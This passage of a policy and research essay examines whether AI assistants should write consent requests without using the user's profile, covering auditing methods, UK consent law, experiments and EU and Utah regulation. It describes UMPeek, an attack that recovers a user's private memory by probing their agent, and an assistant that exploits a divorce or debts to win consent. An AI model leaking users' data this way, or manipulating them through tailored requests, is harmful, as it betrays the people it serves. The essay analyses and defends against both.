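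An auditor could run the same experiment on consent requests. In *InferPriv*, a correct guess is a breach of privacy because a hotel coordinator learns about a stranger's illness. The recipient of a consent request already knows about their own illness, so a correct guess matters only as evidence that the illness affected the request.

The method would need some changes. Huang and colleagues count a guess only if it contains a term from a fixed list for the attribute. That works for diabetes, which leads to requests for refrigerators, but a soothing tone might never lead the judge to write "financial distress". A judge who has to choose among four profiles could use the tone. The auditor should also report results for single requests instead of sets of five.

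### Reconstructing the user model from a series of choices

One request may reveal almost nothing even if a series of them reveals a lot. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present UMPeek, a method that works on series. They designed it as an attack by an outsider, such as a service provider, who exchanges ordinary messages with someone's AI agent but can't see its memory.

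UMPeek looks for choices the outsider's message left open. If the outsider asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the agent recommends vegetarian places, UMPeek records the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the task to see whether the choice recurs, then switches to a different task, such as arranging catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy one counts against it. If the outsider had asked for meat, the menu would not be evidence either way, because the agent wasn't free to choose. UMPeek keeps only hypotheses with enough support and no contradictions.

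Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on four sets of personalization tasks with three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up messages. UMPeek's conclusions about users matched the reference facts with an average F1 score of 0.619, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.100. In a smaller test, conclusions drawn from the agent's first reply alone scored 0.003. Adding about 15 follow-ups in a fixed order raised the score to 0.281, while adding about 15 that UMPeek chose based on earlier replies raised it to 0.651.

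Li and colleagues also tested UMPeek on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented histories and at most three messages per target. UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best alternative 0.180, although on Google's service the margins of error overlapped. They used only 20 facts per service, and had already confirmed that the service had stored each one. The scores therefore measure how well UMPeek recovers stored facts, not how much the services store.

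An auditor could apply this method to consent requests by opening test accounts, giving each one a known history, and setting the AI tasks that require several permissions. The AI would choose the data, period and purpose of each request, and the hour at which to make it. A single late-night request proves little, but if an account with a history of insomnia gets its requests for bank, email and calendar access at two in the morning, while other accounts with the same tasks get theirs at noon, the history is the likely explanation.

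One of the defences that Li and colleagues tested amounts to a continuous swap test. For every personalized choice, the system also works out what it would have chosen without personalization, and it withholds choices once the differences reveal too much. UMPeek's average score was 0.187 under this defence, compared with 0.32 and 0.44 under two that only screen each reply. The defence also made the agents worse at personalized tasks, but this would matter less for a consent request, which isn't supposed to be personalized. A system that can write the unpersonalized request can just send it, so there would be no need to compare wordings. The comparison would be more useful for decisions about whether to ask, when to ask and what to ask for.

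### What access an auditor would need

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the company lets them see.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts on the live service | Whether different histories lead to different requests, times or silence | Targeting of people unlike the test accounts |
| A private copy of the system | Swaps with a fixed action description, repeated thousands of times | Differences between the copy and the live service |
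| Logs of real decisions to ask or not to ask | Who gets requests, when and for which permissions | The reason for a pattern |
| Code and data connections | Whether the profile can reach the writer or the software that sets the time | Personal information that the assistant passes on through permitted fields |

Test accounts don't require the company's cooperation, but they give the auditor the least control. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an outsider can't return a live service to its earlier state between trials, so the auditor needs many accounts, each randomly assigned a history. An outsider also can't tell which part of a service caused a difference between accounts. In their example, Google might pass information to an advertiser, whose response then changes the ads. A separate scheduling tool could likewise make a consent request depend on the person's profile, even if the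 model that writes the text never receives that profile.

With a private copy of the system, the auditor can reset it before each run and use invented profiles, which avoids exposing real ones. The auditor can also fix the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words, so nearly every difference between two runs comes from the profile. Probes of the model's activations could add some evidence about the attributes the probes were trained to read.

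The logs have to include the occasions when a task needed some data and the system didn't ask for it. In the example of the 1,000 people, a log of sent messages would contain 500 identical texts and no sign of the other 500. The auditor also needs the system's predictions about those people, or at least a code for the group it placed each of them in, to see whether its decisions not to ask matched the predictions.

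How much of this access the auditor needs depends on the design. If the company stores one text for each form, software can compare every message sent with the stored text, and the auditor can concentrate on who gets which form and when. If a fresh model writes each request, the auditor has to read the code to confirm that only the action description reaches the model. If the profile is in the model's context and the company merely tells the model to ignore it, the auditor can only run statistical tests, and would have to repeat them whenever the model or its prompt changes.

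## What would people lose, and would a weaker rule do?

An assistant that knows a person well may know about a danger the person has overlooked, but it can't mention that danger if it must ask for consent without using what it knows about them. Doctors face a similar problem whenever they ask for consent, and under UK law they are now expected to use what they know about the patient.

### What a doctor must tell this patient

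Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which raises the chance that a baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. The risk was about 9–10%, but her doctor didn't mention it, and her son was born with serious disabilities. According to Legal Action Group's case summary, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor didn't mention the risk because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests.

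In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The UK Supreme Court took the part about the particular patient from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*. The patient was already blind in one eye, and an operation carried a risk of blindness in the other, so a risk that many people might accept threatened her with total blindness. A form written for the average patient would have omitted what she most needed to know. The court added that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

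A supporter of blind requests can reply that the patient's blindness in one eye affects what the operation could do to her, so it belongs in the action description, while the surgeon doesn't need to know whether she is lonely or easily reassured. That is a good reply, but someone still has to search what they know about her for facts that change the risk. A system that keeps her history out of the whole process can't do that.

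The case also supports the worry behind blind requests, because Montgomery's doctor left out the risk after predicting what patients would decide if they knew about it. The judges allowed doctors to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor considers unwise. However, the doctor relied on what most women do, so hiding Montgomery's personal details from the doctor wouldn't have prevented the omission.

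### Warnings that fit the reader

Some legal scholars want personalized disclosure far beyond medicine. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), Porat and Strahilevitz argue that the best criticisms of mandatory disclosure are really criticisms of impersonal disclosure. A University of Chicago Law School summary of a lecture on the same subject, *Personalizing default rules and disclosure with big data* (2014), gives the example of an old man allergic to peanuts and a pregnant woman who can't eat gluten, who see the same product warnings though they need different information.

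In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat imagine loan disclosures that fit each borrower's needs and mental capacity. Public Citizen's *Paper Explores How Big Data Could Lead to Personalized Disclosures* describes a similar proposal by Christoph Busch to replace standard notices in consumer and privacy law with ones based on a person's informational needs and preferences. Many consent requests from AI assistants are privacy notices of this kind.

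Tailored requests can spare people warnings that don't apply to them. Suppose a permission carries 30 unusual risks, each applying independently to 1% of people. If every request listed all 30, about 74% of people would find nothing that applied to them. Many people would stop reading such lists, including some of the 26% to whom at least one risk applied. A tailored request would show people 0.3 warnings on average.

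But these scholars are mainly discussing disclosures that the law prescribes for the reader's benefit. A company that wants access to someone's bank statements has a reason to leave out risks that would lead the person to refuse. The case for tailored warnings is therefore much stronger when the company can't leave those risks out.

### The shared tablet

Suppose the person in the bank example told their assistant in March that their ex had kept the family tablet, which still opens the person's email. In June, the assistant seeks consent to read the person's bank statements and email them a summary of payments every Friday. In a blind request, it accurately describes which statements it would read, for how long, and where it would send the summaries. The person has forgotten about the tablet and agrees. The first summary lists a deposit paid to a letting agent, and the ex learns that the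 person is moving and roughly where.

The person would have refused if the request had also said, "Your ex may still be able to open this inbox on the tablet." The assistant had that information, but the writer of the request didn't, and the writer's form had no field for it.

A company could easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose 60% of 1,000 people agree to the blind request. Ten of the 1,000 have an inbox that an ex can open, and six of those ten agree, but only one would agree after reading the warning. Including the warning would therefore lower the overall approval rate only to 59.5%. The tests for tailoring wouldn't reveal the omission either, because everyone received the same text.

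The company could give everyone a general warning, such as "Anyone who can open your email could read these summaries." That might remind the person of the tablet, and it is probably the best solution for a common risk. But giving everyone a warning for each rare risk would produce the list of 30 again.

The company could instead write a fixed warning for each rare risk in advance and have a separate program check the person's history for signs of that risk. If the program finds the remark about the tablet, it adds the matching warning to the request. It can't write anything else, and it has no access to predictions about whether the person will agree. This rule is weaker than strict blindness because the person's history can affect the request, but only by adding warnings.

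The assistant asking for permission shouldn't control the program, because an assistant that learns from approvals could learn to leave out warnings that lead to refusals, much as Montgomery's doctor did. The company could also test each warning by showing it to a random half of the people it applies to and comparing how many in each half agree. The test would have to use invented situations, since withholding a real warning from half of the people at risk would be wrong. If a warning makes people more likely to say yes, it may be building trust more than explaining a danger.

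No list will include every danger. If nobody thought to list shared tablets, the program wouldn't check for them, while an assistant free to use everything it knew might have noticed the danger. Better wording in the template can't fully make up for this loss.

### Which personal facts people want an assistant to use

A warning about the tablet also shows that the system remembers the ex. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chats. The users were least comfortable with the platform using inferences about relationships, with an average comfort rating of 3.11 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for inferences about their interests.

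Accurate inferences weren't always welcome. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. Twelve of the 18 participants objected to inferences from a part of their life outside their main use of ChatGPT. One of them used it mostly for work and saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters.

People were also more comfortable with intrusive inferences they could have predicted (3.2 on average) than with ones that surprised them (1.7). The person with the tablet told the assistant about it directly, so they might tolerate the warning, but they might not tolerate a guess that the ex was controlling. Comfort also rose with usefulness, and a fact that prevents a serious mistake is very useful.

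One participant found a system "changing how it talks to you" creepier than visible recommendations. Choosing a soothing tone because of the divorce would be a change of that sort, while in the tablet warning the AI openly states which fact it is relying on. But these are the views of a small group, mostly young and familiar with AI.

### Five days with a personalized adviser

People might also lose something if an assistant that usually remembers them suddenly wrote as if it didn't know them. The best evidence on how people respond to personalization over several days comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered trial by Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long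 questionnaire, and a third group's received no personal information from outside the current conversation.

People noticed the personalization, but it made little difference to how they felt about the chatbot. As the days passed, they felt closer to it and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalization had no clear effect on how creepy they found the chatbot, how appropriate its answers seemed, or how much they regretted sharing information. If five days of personalized advice changes these feelings so little, one plain request for permission is unlikely to make a friendly service feel unfriendly.

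The same result shows a limit of blind requests. People also grew closer to the chatbot that had no profile. An assistant could therefore build trust over many conversations and benefit from it when it asks for permission, even if the request is completely blind.

After the first day, people with either personalized chatbot reported being less willing to take its advice than people with an unpersonalized one, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel presumptuous. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no memories, only instructions on how to personalize. These apparently reduced willingness almost as much as instructions plus a full profile, so the wording of the instructions may explain most of the effect.

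Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and faster in the questionnaire group than in the group without personalization. By the paper's estimates, the questionnaire group had made up about half of its shortfall by the fifth day. A short experiment can therefore underestimate how much personalization would influence people once they got used to it.

The memory group also seemed to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures in the group's conversations and 3.04 in those without personalization, and the number grew faster over the five days in the memory group. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (P = 0.052). People in the memory group didn't report sharing more, so they may not have noticed. An assistant that remembers people could therefore gather more material for tailoring its later requests.

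The trial concerned relationship advice, and the chatbot wasn't asking for anything. It also tested only information people had stated, not the model's guesses about them. It can't show how people would react to a tailored request for their bank statements.

### Making a request easier to understand

The more everyday losses concern language, reading level and disability. Someone who reads only Portuguese can't give informed consent to a request written in English, and a blind person may need a version that works with a screen reader. A person with a learning disability may need short sentences or a recording. A strict rule that ignored these needs would make the request useless to some people, even though it would protect them from manipulation.

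Most of these needs don't require the writer to know anything about the person. The company can prepare every version in advance, and software can pick one using settings the person chose. Twenty languages, three reading levels and four formats would make 240 versions of each message. Choosing among them can carry up to 7.9 bits of information, but this does little harm if the versions say the same thing and nobody selected them for their power to persuade.

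Reading level is the hardest case. People who struggle to read may not look for a simpler-text setting, or may be embarrassed to use it. An assistant could infer from their messages that they need simpler text, but the same inference may identify people who are easier to pressure. Sending everyone the simplest accurate version, with details one tap away, would often avoid the problem, because tailoring adds little to understanding if one version is the clearest for nearly everyone.

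Where people do need different explanations, a company might promise to use personal information only to help them understand, never to get them to agree. The UK Supreme Court quotes professional guidance that makes a similar distinction for doctors, who should explain the options and may recommend one, but must not pressure the patient to accept it. The judges also accepted that explaining a risk well takes skill, but denied that this skill entitles the doctor to decide whether the patient hears about it.

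The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to a particular text, because a simpler explanation can also lead more people to agree. Some people who refuse a request because they don't understand it would agree to a clearer version for good reasons, while others would agree because the simpler version made the action sound trivial.

Suppose a company tries four versions of the bank request on people who find reading difficult, then asks them how long it would keep copies of their statements.

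| Version | Know how long the company keeps copies | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 45% | 40% |
| Short sentences, with the copies mentioned early | 80% | 50% |
| Short sentences, with the copies mentioned last | 45% | 60% |
| Short sentences, copies mentioned early, soothing opening | 80% | 60% |

A comprehension check catches the version that mentions the copies last, which gets more people to agree without helping them understand what happens to the copies. It doesn't distinguish between the two versions that 80% of people understand. If the company picks the soothing one, it can truthfully say that no other version is clearer, but it has still used an explanation to get 10 more people in 100 to agree.

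The company could choose the text without seeing the approval rates, by quizzing volunteers on each version and keeping the one they understand best. Nothing would then steer the system toward the soothing opening. The chosen text doesn't reveal why the company chose it, and an auditor can check which numbers the company used far more easily than its intentions. The quiz would need to cover the risks and how to refuse, because a system that learned only from questions about the benefits would learn to explain only those.

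### Personal facts for a fixed list of purposes

A company could turn these exceptions into a general rule that lets the assistant use personal facts in a consent request only for listed purposes, such as language, accessibility and individual risks. This fits Monteiro and colleagues' finding that people care whether information is used for the reason they shared it. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a business class and objected when the system recorded acting as a personal interest. Someone who mentions poor eyesight to get larger type could reasonably object if the assistant used it to judge how carefully they would read.

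A list of permitted purposes is hard to enforce if the profile is in the model's context, because the list is then only an instruction and can't reliably keep the rest of the profile out of the wording. The list works better if each fact goes only to the program that needs it. For example, the language setting goes to the program that picks the translation, and the remark about the tablet goes to the program that adds warnings, but the model that writes the text receives neither.

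In that form, the rule keeps nearly all the protection of a blind request, and people lose much less. It becomes weak if the company can add a purpose such as "relevance" or "a better experience", because almost any tailoring would fit that purpose.

### Explaining only when the person asks

Another compromise is to send everyone a blind request and let the assistant draw on what it knows about a person only if they ask for a personal explanation. Someone who doesn't understand "checking-account statements" could then get an example from their own bills.

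But the person with the tablet wouldn't ask about it, because they have forgotten that it matters. The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement in medicine, under which doctors had to reveal some risks only if the patient asked. The judges pointed out that the patients who know the least, and need the information most, are the least able to ask good questions and can only say that they are worried. Many patients also feel too intimidated to ask.

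Letting people ask for an explanation works for words they don't understand, but not for risks they don't know about. A button labelled "Check this against what I've told you" would help a little, since the person wouldn't have to know what to ask. The assistant should then give only facts that bear on the risk, because an open-ended personal explanation would bring back the tailored conversation that the blind request was meant to prevent.

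### Telling people that a request is tailored

A company could also let the assistant tailor its requests but require it to say that it does. This would be easy to do, and people could still benefit from tailored explanations. The notice would protect them only if it helped them resist the tailoring.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested such notices on political ads in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. They chose people who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, and used a language model to find real Facebook ads likely to appeal to each type. Each person rated ten ads that fit their personality and five that didn't. Five of the fitting ads, chosen at random, appeared behind a warning that the person had to close. In the later studies, the warning began, "This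 advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

The table shows the results in points on a five-point scale of persuasiveness.

| Study | Advantage of fitting ads without a warning | Reduction from the warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically significant, and only narrowly (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, because in all three studies the effect fell within a range they treated as practically zero. But that range extended to 0.126 points, which is most of the advantage they were trying to remove. The results are good evidence that the warning doesn't eliminate the advantage, but it may still remove a modest part.

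The ads were also less like consent requests than the title may suggest. The comparison ads suited a different personality, so the targeted ads may have done better partly because the comparison ads fit their readers badly. People rated how persuasive they found each ad, but nobody measured whether it changed what they did. They were told in the instructions that the targeting relied on their answers to an earlier survey. Carrella and colleagues note that people object more when a company has inferred the information or tracked them across websites, so a warning about those practices might work better.

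They also suggest that some people may have read the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. The same could easily happen with an assistant, because "I wrote this using what I know about you" sounds like a favour, especially from a system that has just found someone the right camera equipment or rearranged a difficult week.

Disclosure still lets regulators and journalists know which requests to examine, and a link to the untailored version would let people compare it with the tailored one. But disclosure is the weakest of these substitutes for blindness, because it leaves people to resist an influence they may be unable to recognize even after a warning.

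### Asking for permission to tailor

The remaining option is to let people choose. Some would be happy for an assistant to use everything it knows about them when it asks them for something, and forbidding this seems paternalistic. If people can consent to sharing their bank statements, they should presumably be able to consent to tailored requests too.

The question "May I use what I know about you when I ask for permission?" is itself a consent request. If the assistant tailors it, it has already done what it is asking permission to do, and any doubts about tailored consent apply to the person's answer. Asking for permission to tailor that question raises the same problem, and so on without end.

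The company can stop the regress with a blind request, which asks everyone the same plain question at the same point without using their profile. The assistant can then tailor its later requests to those who agree. An opt-in therefore needs at least one blind request to get started, so it can't fully replace them. The company could avoid even that one by putting the choice in the settings and never prompting anyone to change it, but few people would then find it.

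The larger problem is that a single answer would let the assistant influence someone using a user model that didn't exist when they agreed. A person might agree in January, when the assistant knows their favorite restaurants, and still be bound by that answer in June, when it knows about their divorce and their fears. Choosing in advance might also make people less careful later. In Yan's experiment, people who first set their own permission rules approved more of the unnecessary actions they were later asked about.

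Asking again before every tailored request would solve this but double the number of prompts. Monteiro and colleagues found that people wanted to approve each action an outside tool took, but warned that so many decisions could become too great a burden. They also argue that a single switch doesn't match the range of people's concerns, since someone may accept one use of an inference and reject another.

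A narrower opt-in would be easier to defend. People could let the assistant use particular facts for a particular kind of request, such as their medical conditions when it asks to share health data. The permission could expire after a few months, and the company would use the same blind text for each renewal request, however much the assistant had learned about the person by then.

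## Which laws and company rules already limit requests based on a profile?

None of the rules below requires a company to ask for consent without using a profile. The closest is a Utah law about advertisements. Laws can restrict what information a company holds about people, whom it approaches, or how it words its message. Blind requests need a limit on wording, but most laws restrict wording only when it is deceptive or manipulative.

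### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

The Utah Legislature's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), regulates chatbots that offer something like therapy. A company that supplies one may not use what a person types to decide whether to show them an ad, to choose which product to advertise, or to "customize how an advertisement is presented".

The ban on customizing is very close to a blind-request rule. The company may use a person's messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, but the text makes no such exception for how it presents the ad. If someone tells the chatbot that they dread weekends alone, the company could apparently pick that moment to advertise its paid version, but it couldn't base the ad's wording on what they said.

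The law wouldn't stop the tailored bank request, though. It covers a chatbot only if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and the supplier presents it, or a reasonable person would see it, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. An assistant that manages email meets neither requirement. The chapter doesn't define "advertisement", and a request to read someone's statements may not be one. Even a chatbot the law covers could use a data broker's profile to tailor its ads, because the ban applies only to content the person gave the chatbot.

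A separate section bars suppliers from selling users' messages or, with some exceptions, sharing them. Utah can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. According to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI*, a supplier has a defence if it follows a policy that meets the law's requirements and has filed that policy with the state.

### Profiling and advertisements in the EU

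The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) restricts how online platforms choose who sees an ad. They may not show people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, or target ads at users by profiling them when reasonably certain that they are minors. The DSA uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, it includes automated processing of personal data to analyse or predict someone's economic situation, health, interests or behaviour. Most of an AI assistant's model of a user would fall under this definition.

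Sensitive data is a much narrower category that includes health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not divorce or debt. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, notes that the EU's highest court has extended the category to data from which someone could infer a sensitive characteristic with enough likelihood. So a note that the person sees a therapist would probably count as health data, but a note that they worry about bills probably wouldn't.

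The DSA also doesn't cover the bank request because the request isn't an advertisement under its definition, which requires that someone pay the platform to promote a message. Nobody pays the assistant's provider to ask for access to bank statements. A private chat with an assistant also falls outside the definition of an online platform, which requires a service that spreads users' information to the public.

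### Consent and purpose in the GDPR

The GDPR regulates requests for consent directly, at least where a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using personal data. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A written request must be in plain language and kept separate from other matters, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The tailored bank request meets these requirements about as well as the blind one, since both contain the same action description. If saying yes takes one tap and withdrawing takes a search through Settings, both requests fail the requirement on withdrawal.

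The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in 2020 that consent is invalid if inappropriate pressure or influence prevents someone from exercising their free will. Appealing to a person's divorce when asking for consent might be inappropriate influence, but it would be hard to show that it stopped them from choosing freely. The Board's guidelines are mostly about other kinds of pressure, such as an employer's power over staff, or a service that people can use only if they agree to unrelated data collection.

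A better argument rests on purpose limitation, the rule that a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way incompatible with them. Suppose the person mentioned the divorce so that the assistant would leave their ex out of a travel plan. Using that remark to obtain the person's bank statements is a different purpose. To decide whether the two purposes are compatible, a regulator would consider how closely they are linked, the context in which the person gave the information, how sensitive the information is, the likely consequences and any safeguards.

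This argument applies even if the tailoring failed or the message never mentioned the divorce. Using the remark only to choose a soothing tone is still using it. The company would probably answer that its privacy notice lists "personalizing our services" as a purpose. A regulator could reply that this isn't specific enough, but the outcome would depend on the notice and on what people could reasonably expect from it.

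If a request counts as direct marketing, the GDPR also gives people something like a right to have it made without using their profile. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* describes the right to object at any time to the use of one's data for direct marketing, including related profiling. An invitation to try a paid feature that reads bank statements might well count as direct marketing, but a request for permission to finish a job the person had already asked for probably wouldn't. The right protects only people who know about it and use it.

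These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that governments were negotiating amendments to the GDPR in February 2026.

### Manipulation and misfortune

The EU's AI Act deals with wording more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

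The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mention a case close to the example, in which AI uses an individual's personal data to tailor messages so persuasive that they create significant harm. The guidelines also say that heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but that loneliness does not because anyone can experience it. By that reasoning, serious debts might bring the person under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but the divorce alone wouldn't.

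Both bans require significant harm, so they probably don't cover the bank request. Thirty days of access to statements, for a job that is useful to the person, is unlikely to meet that requirement.

Ordinary consumer law has no such requirement. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undue influence that is likely to make consumers take decisions they otherwise wouldn't. To judge this, authorities consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent divorce could be such a circumstance, and the assistant's records show that it had this information.

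The directive might not apply, because it protects decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. Courts interpret such decisions broadly, but letting an assistant read one's statements may not count. The regulator would also have to show that the opening was likely to change what people decided. A company could contest that with published evidence, since tailoring added little in most of the experiments.

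### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing this directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the European Parliament and the Council had not yet considered it. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection* (2026) notes that there is no timetable. If Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

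While preparing the proposal, the Commission had concerns very close to the bank example. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists targeted advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as one of them. The proposed ban on personalized advertising is much narrower. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) describes Article 12 as covering only profiling of known minors and profiling that uses sensitive data, so an ad aimed at newly divorced adults would still be legal under that article. In effect, the article extends the DSA's bans from online platforms to other traders.

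Article 13 does take personal circumstances into account, but only for prices. Traders couldn't use profiling to set personalized prices that are reasonably likely to harm people they know to be vulnerable. techUK, a trade association, complains in *The Digital Fairness Act* that the Commission hasn't clarified which misfortunes would count. Traders also wouldn't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so a company that knows nothing about its customers' troubles would find it easier to comply than one with detailed memories of them. This gives companies a small incentive not to learn about those troubles.

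The general rules could apply to the bank request even though the advertising ban doesn't. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that authorities would judge a practice by its effect on an average member of a group made vulnerable by personal circumstances, if the trader could foresee that it would mainly affect that group. A regulator could therefore judge the soothing opening by its effect on recently divorced people, even if its average effect on all customers is small.

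A list of practices that are always unfair supports Article 10. The list includes false claims of scarcity and, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), confirm-shaming (making people feel bad about refusing). A company could do both without knowing anything about the person. Campaigners and academics had asked for more. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wanted to ban misleading consent interfaces and "emotionally manipulative framing", and the DSA Observatory (2026) wanted the law to treat exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability as a breach of the care that traders owe.

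The proposal also includes rules, in Article 26, for AI agents that make contracts for people. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. Article 26 governs when an agent must ask, but in William Fry's account it has no rule against using a profile to word the question. An agent could therefore use everything it knows about someone to persuade them to choose no confirmation. The article also excludes financial services and covers contracts, not access to data.

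The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want a stricter default, with recommendations non-personalized unless people choose otherwise. Extending that default to consent requests would be a small change, but nobody in the article proposes it.

### What AI companies promise

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The false urgency of "tonight" fails that test. The line about money worries is harder to judge, since someone anxious about bills may have a good reason to want overdue ones found. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also rules out psychological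 manipulation and steering users through selective emphasis. But neither document requires the model to write a request without the user's profile, and both depend on the model judging its own words well.

The companies' advertising policies mainly concern who sees an ad. Google bars advertisers from targeting people based on personal hardships, including divorce and financial difficulties, the two facts in the bank example. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using conversations with its AI to personalize ads in most countries. It promised to exclude topics such as health, religion and politics, but didn't list divorce or debt. When OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that the ads wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers and that users could turn personalization off. Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads.

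These policies cover advertisers' messages, so the rule on hardships wouldn't apply if Google's assistant asked for access to someone's bank statements on Google's behalf.

### The tailored bank request under each rule

| Rule | Step it restricts | Does the tailored request break it? | Tailoring it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Choosing whom to show an ad, and which; wording it | No | Anything outside ads in mental health chatbots |
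| DSA advertising bans | Choosing whom to show an ad | No | Ads to adults based on data that isn't sensitive, and all requests that aren't ads |
| GDPR, purpose limitation | Holding and reusing data | Arguably | Uses compatible with the purposes the company specified |
| GDPR, consent | Wording and conditions of the request | Possibly | Influence that leaves people free to refuse |
| AI Act | Wording, if manipulative | Probably not | Influence that is unlikely to cause significant harm |
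| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Wording, if it exploits a misfortune | Possibly | Influence unlikely to change a commercial decision |
| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | Choosing whom to show an ad; setting prices; manipulative design | Possibly | Tailored wording that doesn't manipulate |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models | Wording, if manipulative | Arguably, in part | Accurate and relevant personal appeals |

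The strongest legal arguments against the request rest on the GDPR's purpose limitation and the 2005 directive, but a company with good lawyers could contest both. Utah's legislators avoided that kind of dispute because their ban requires proof only that the company used a person's messages to customize an ad, not that the ad manipulated anyone. Lawmakers who wanted blind requests could apply the same ban to requests for consent, extend it from the person's messages to all personal data, and make exceptions for language, accessibility and warnings about individual risks like the one Montgomery's doctor didn't mention.
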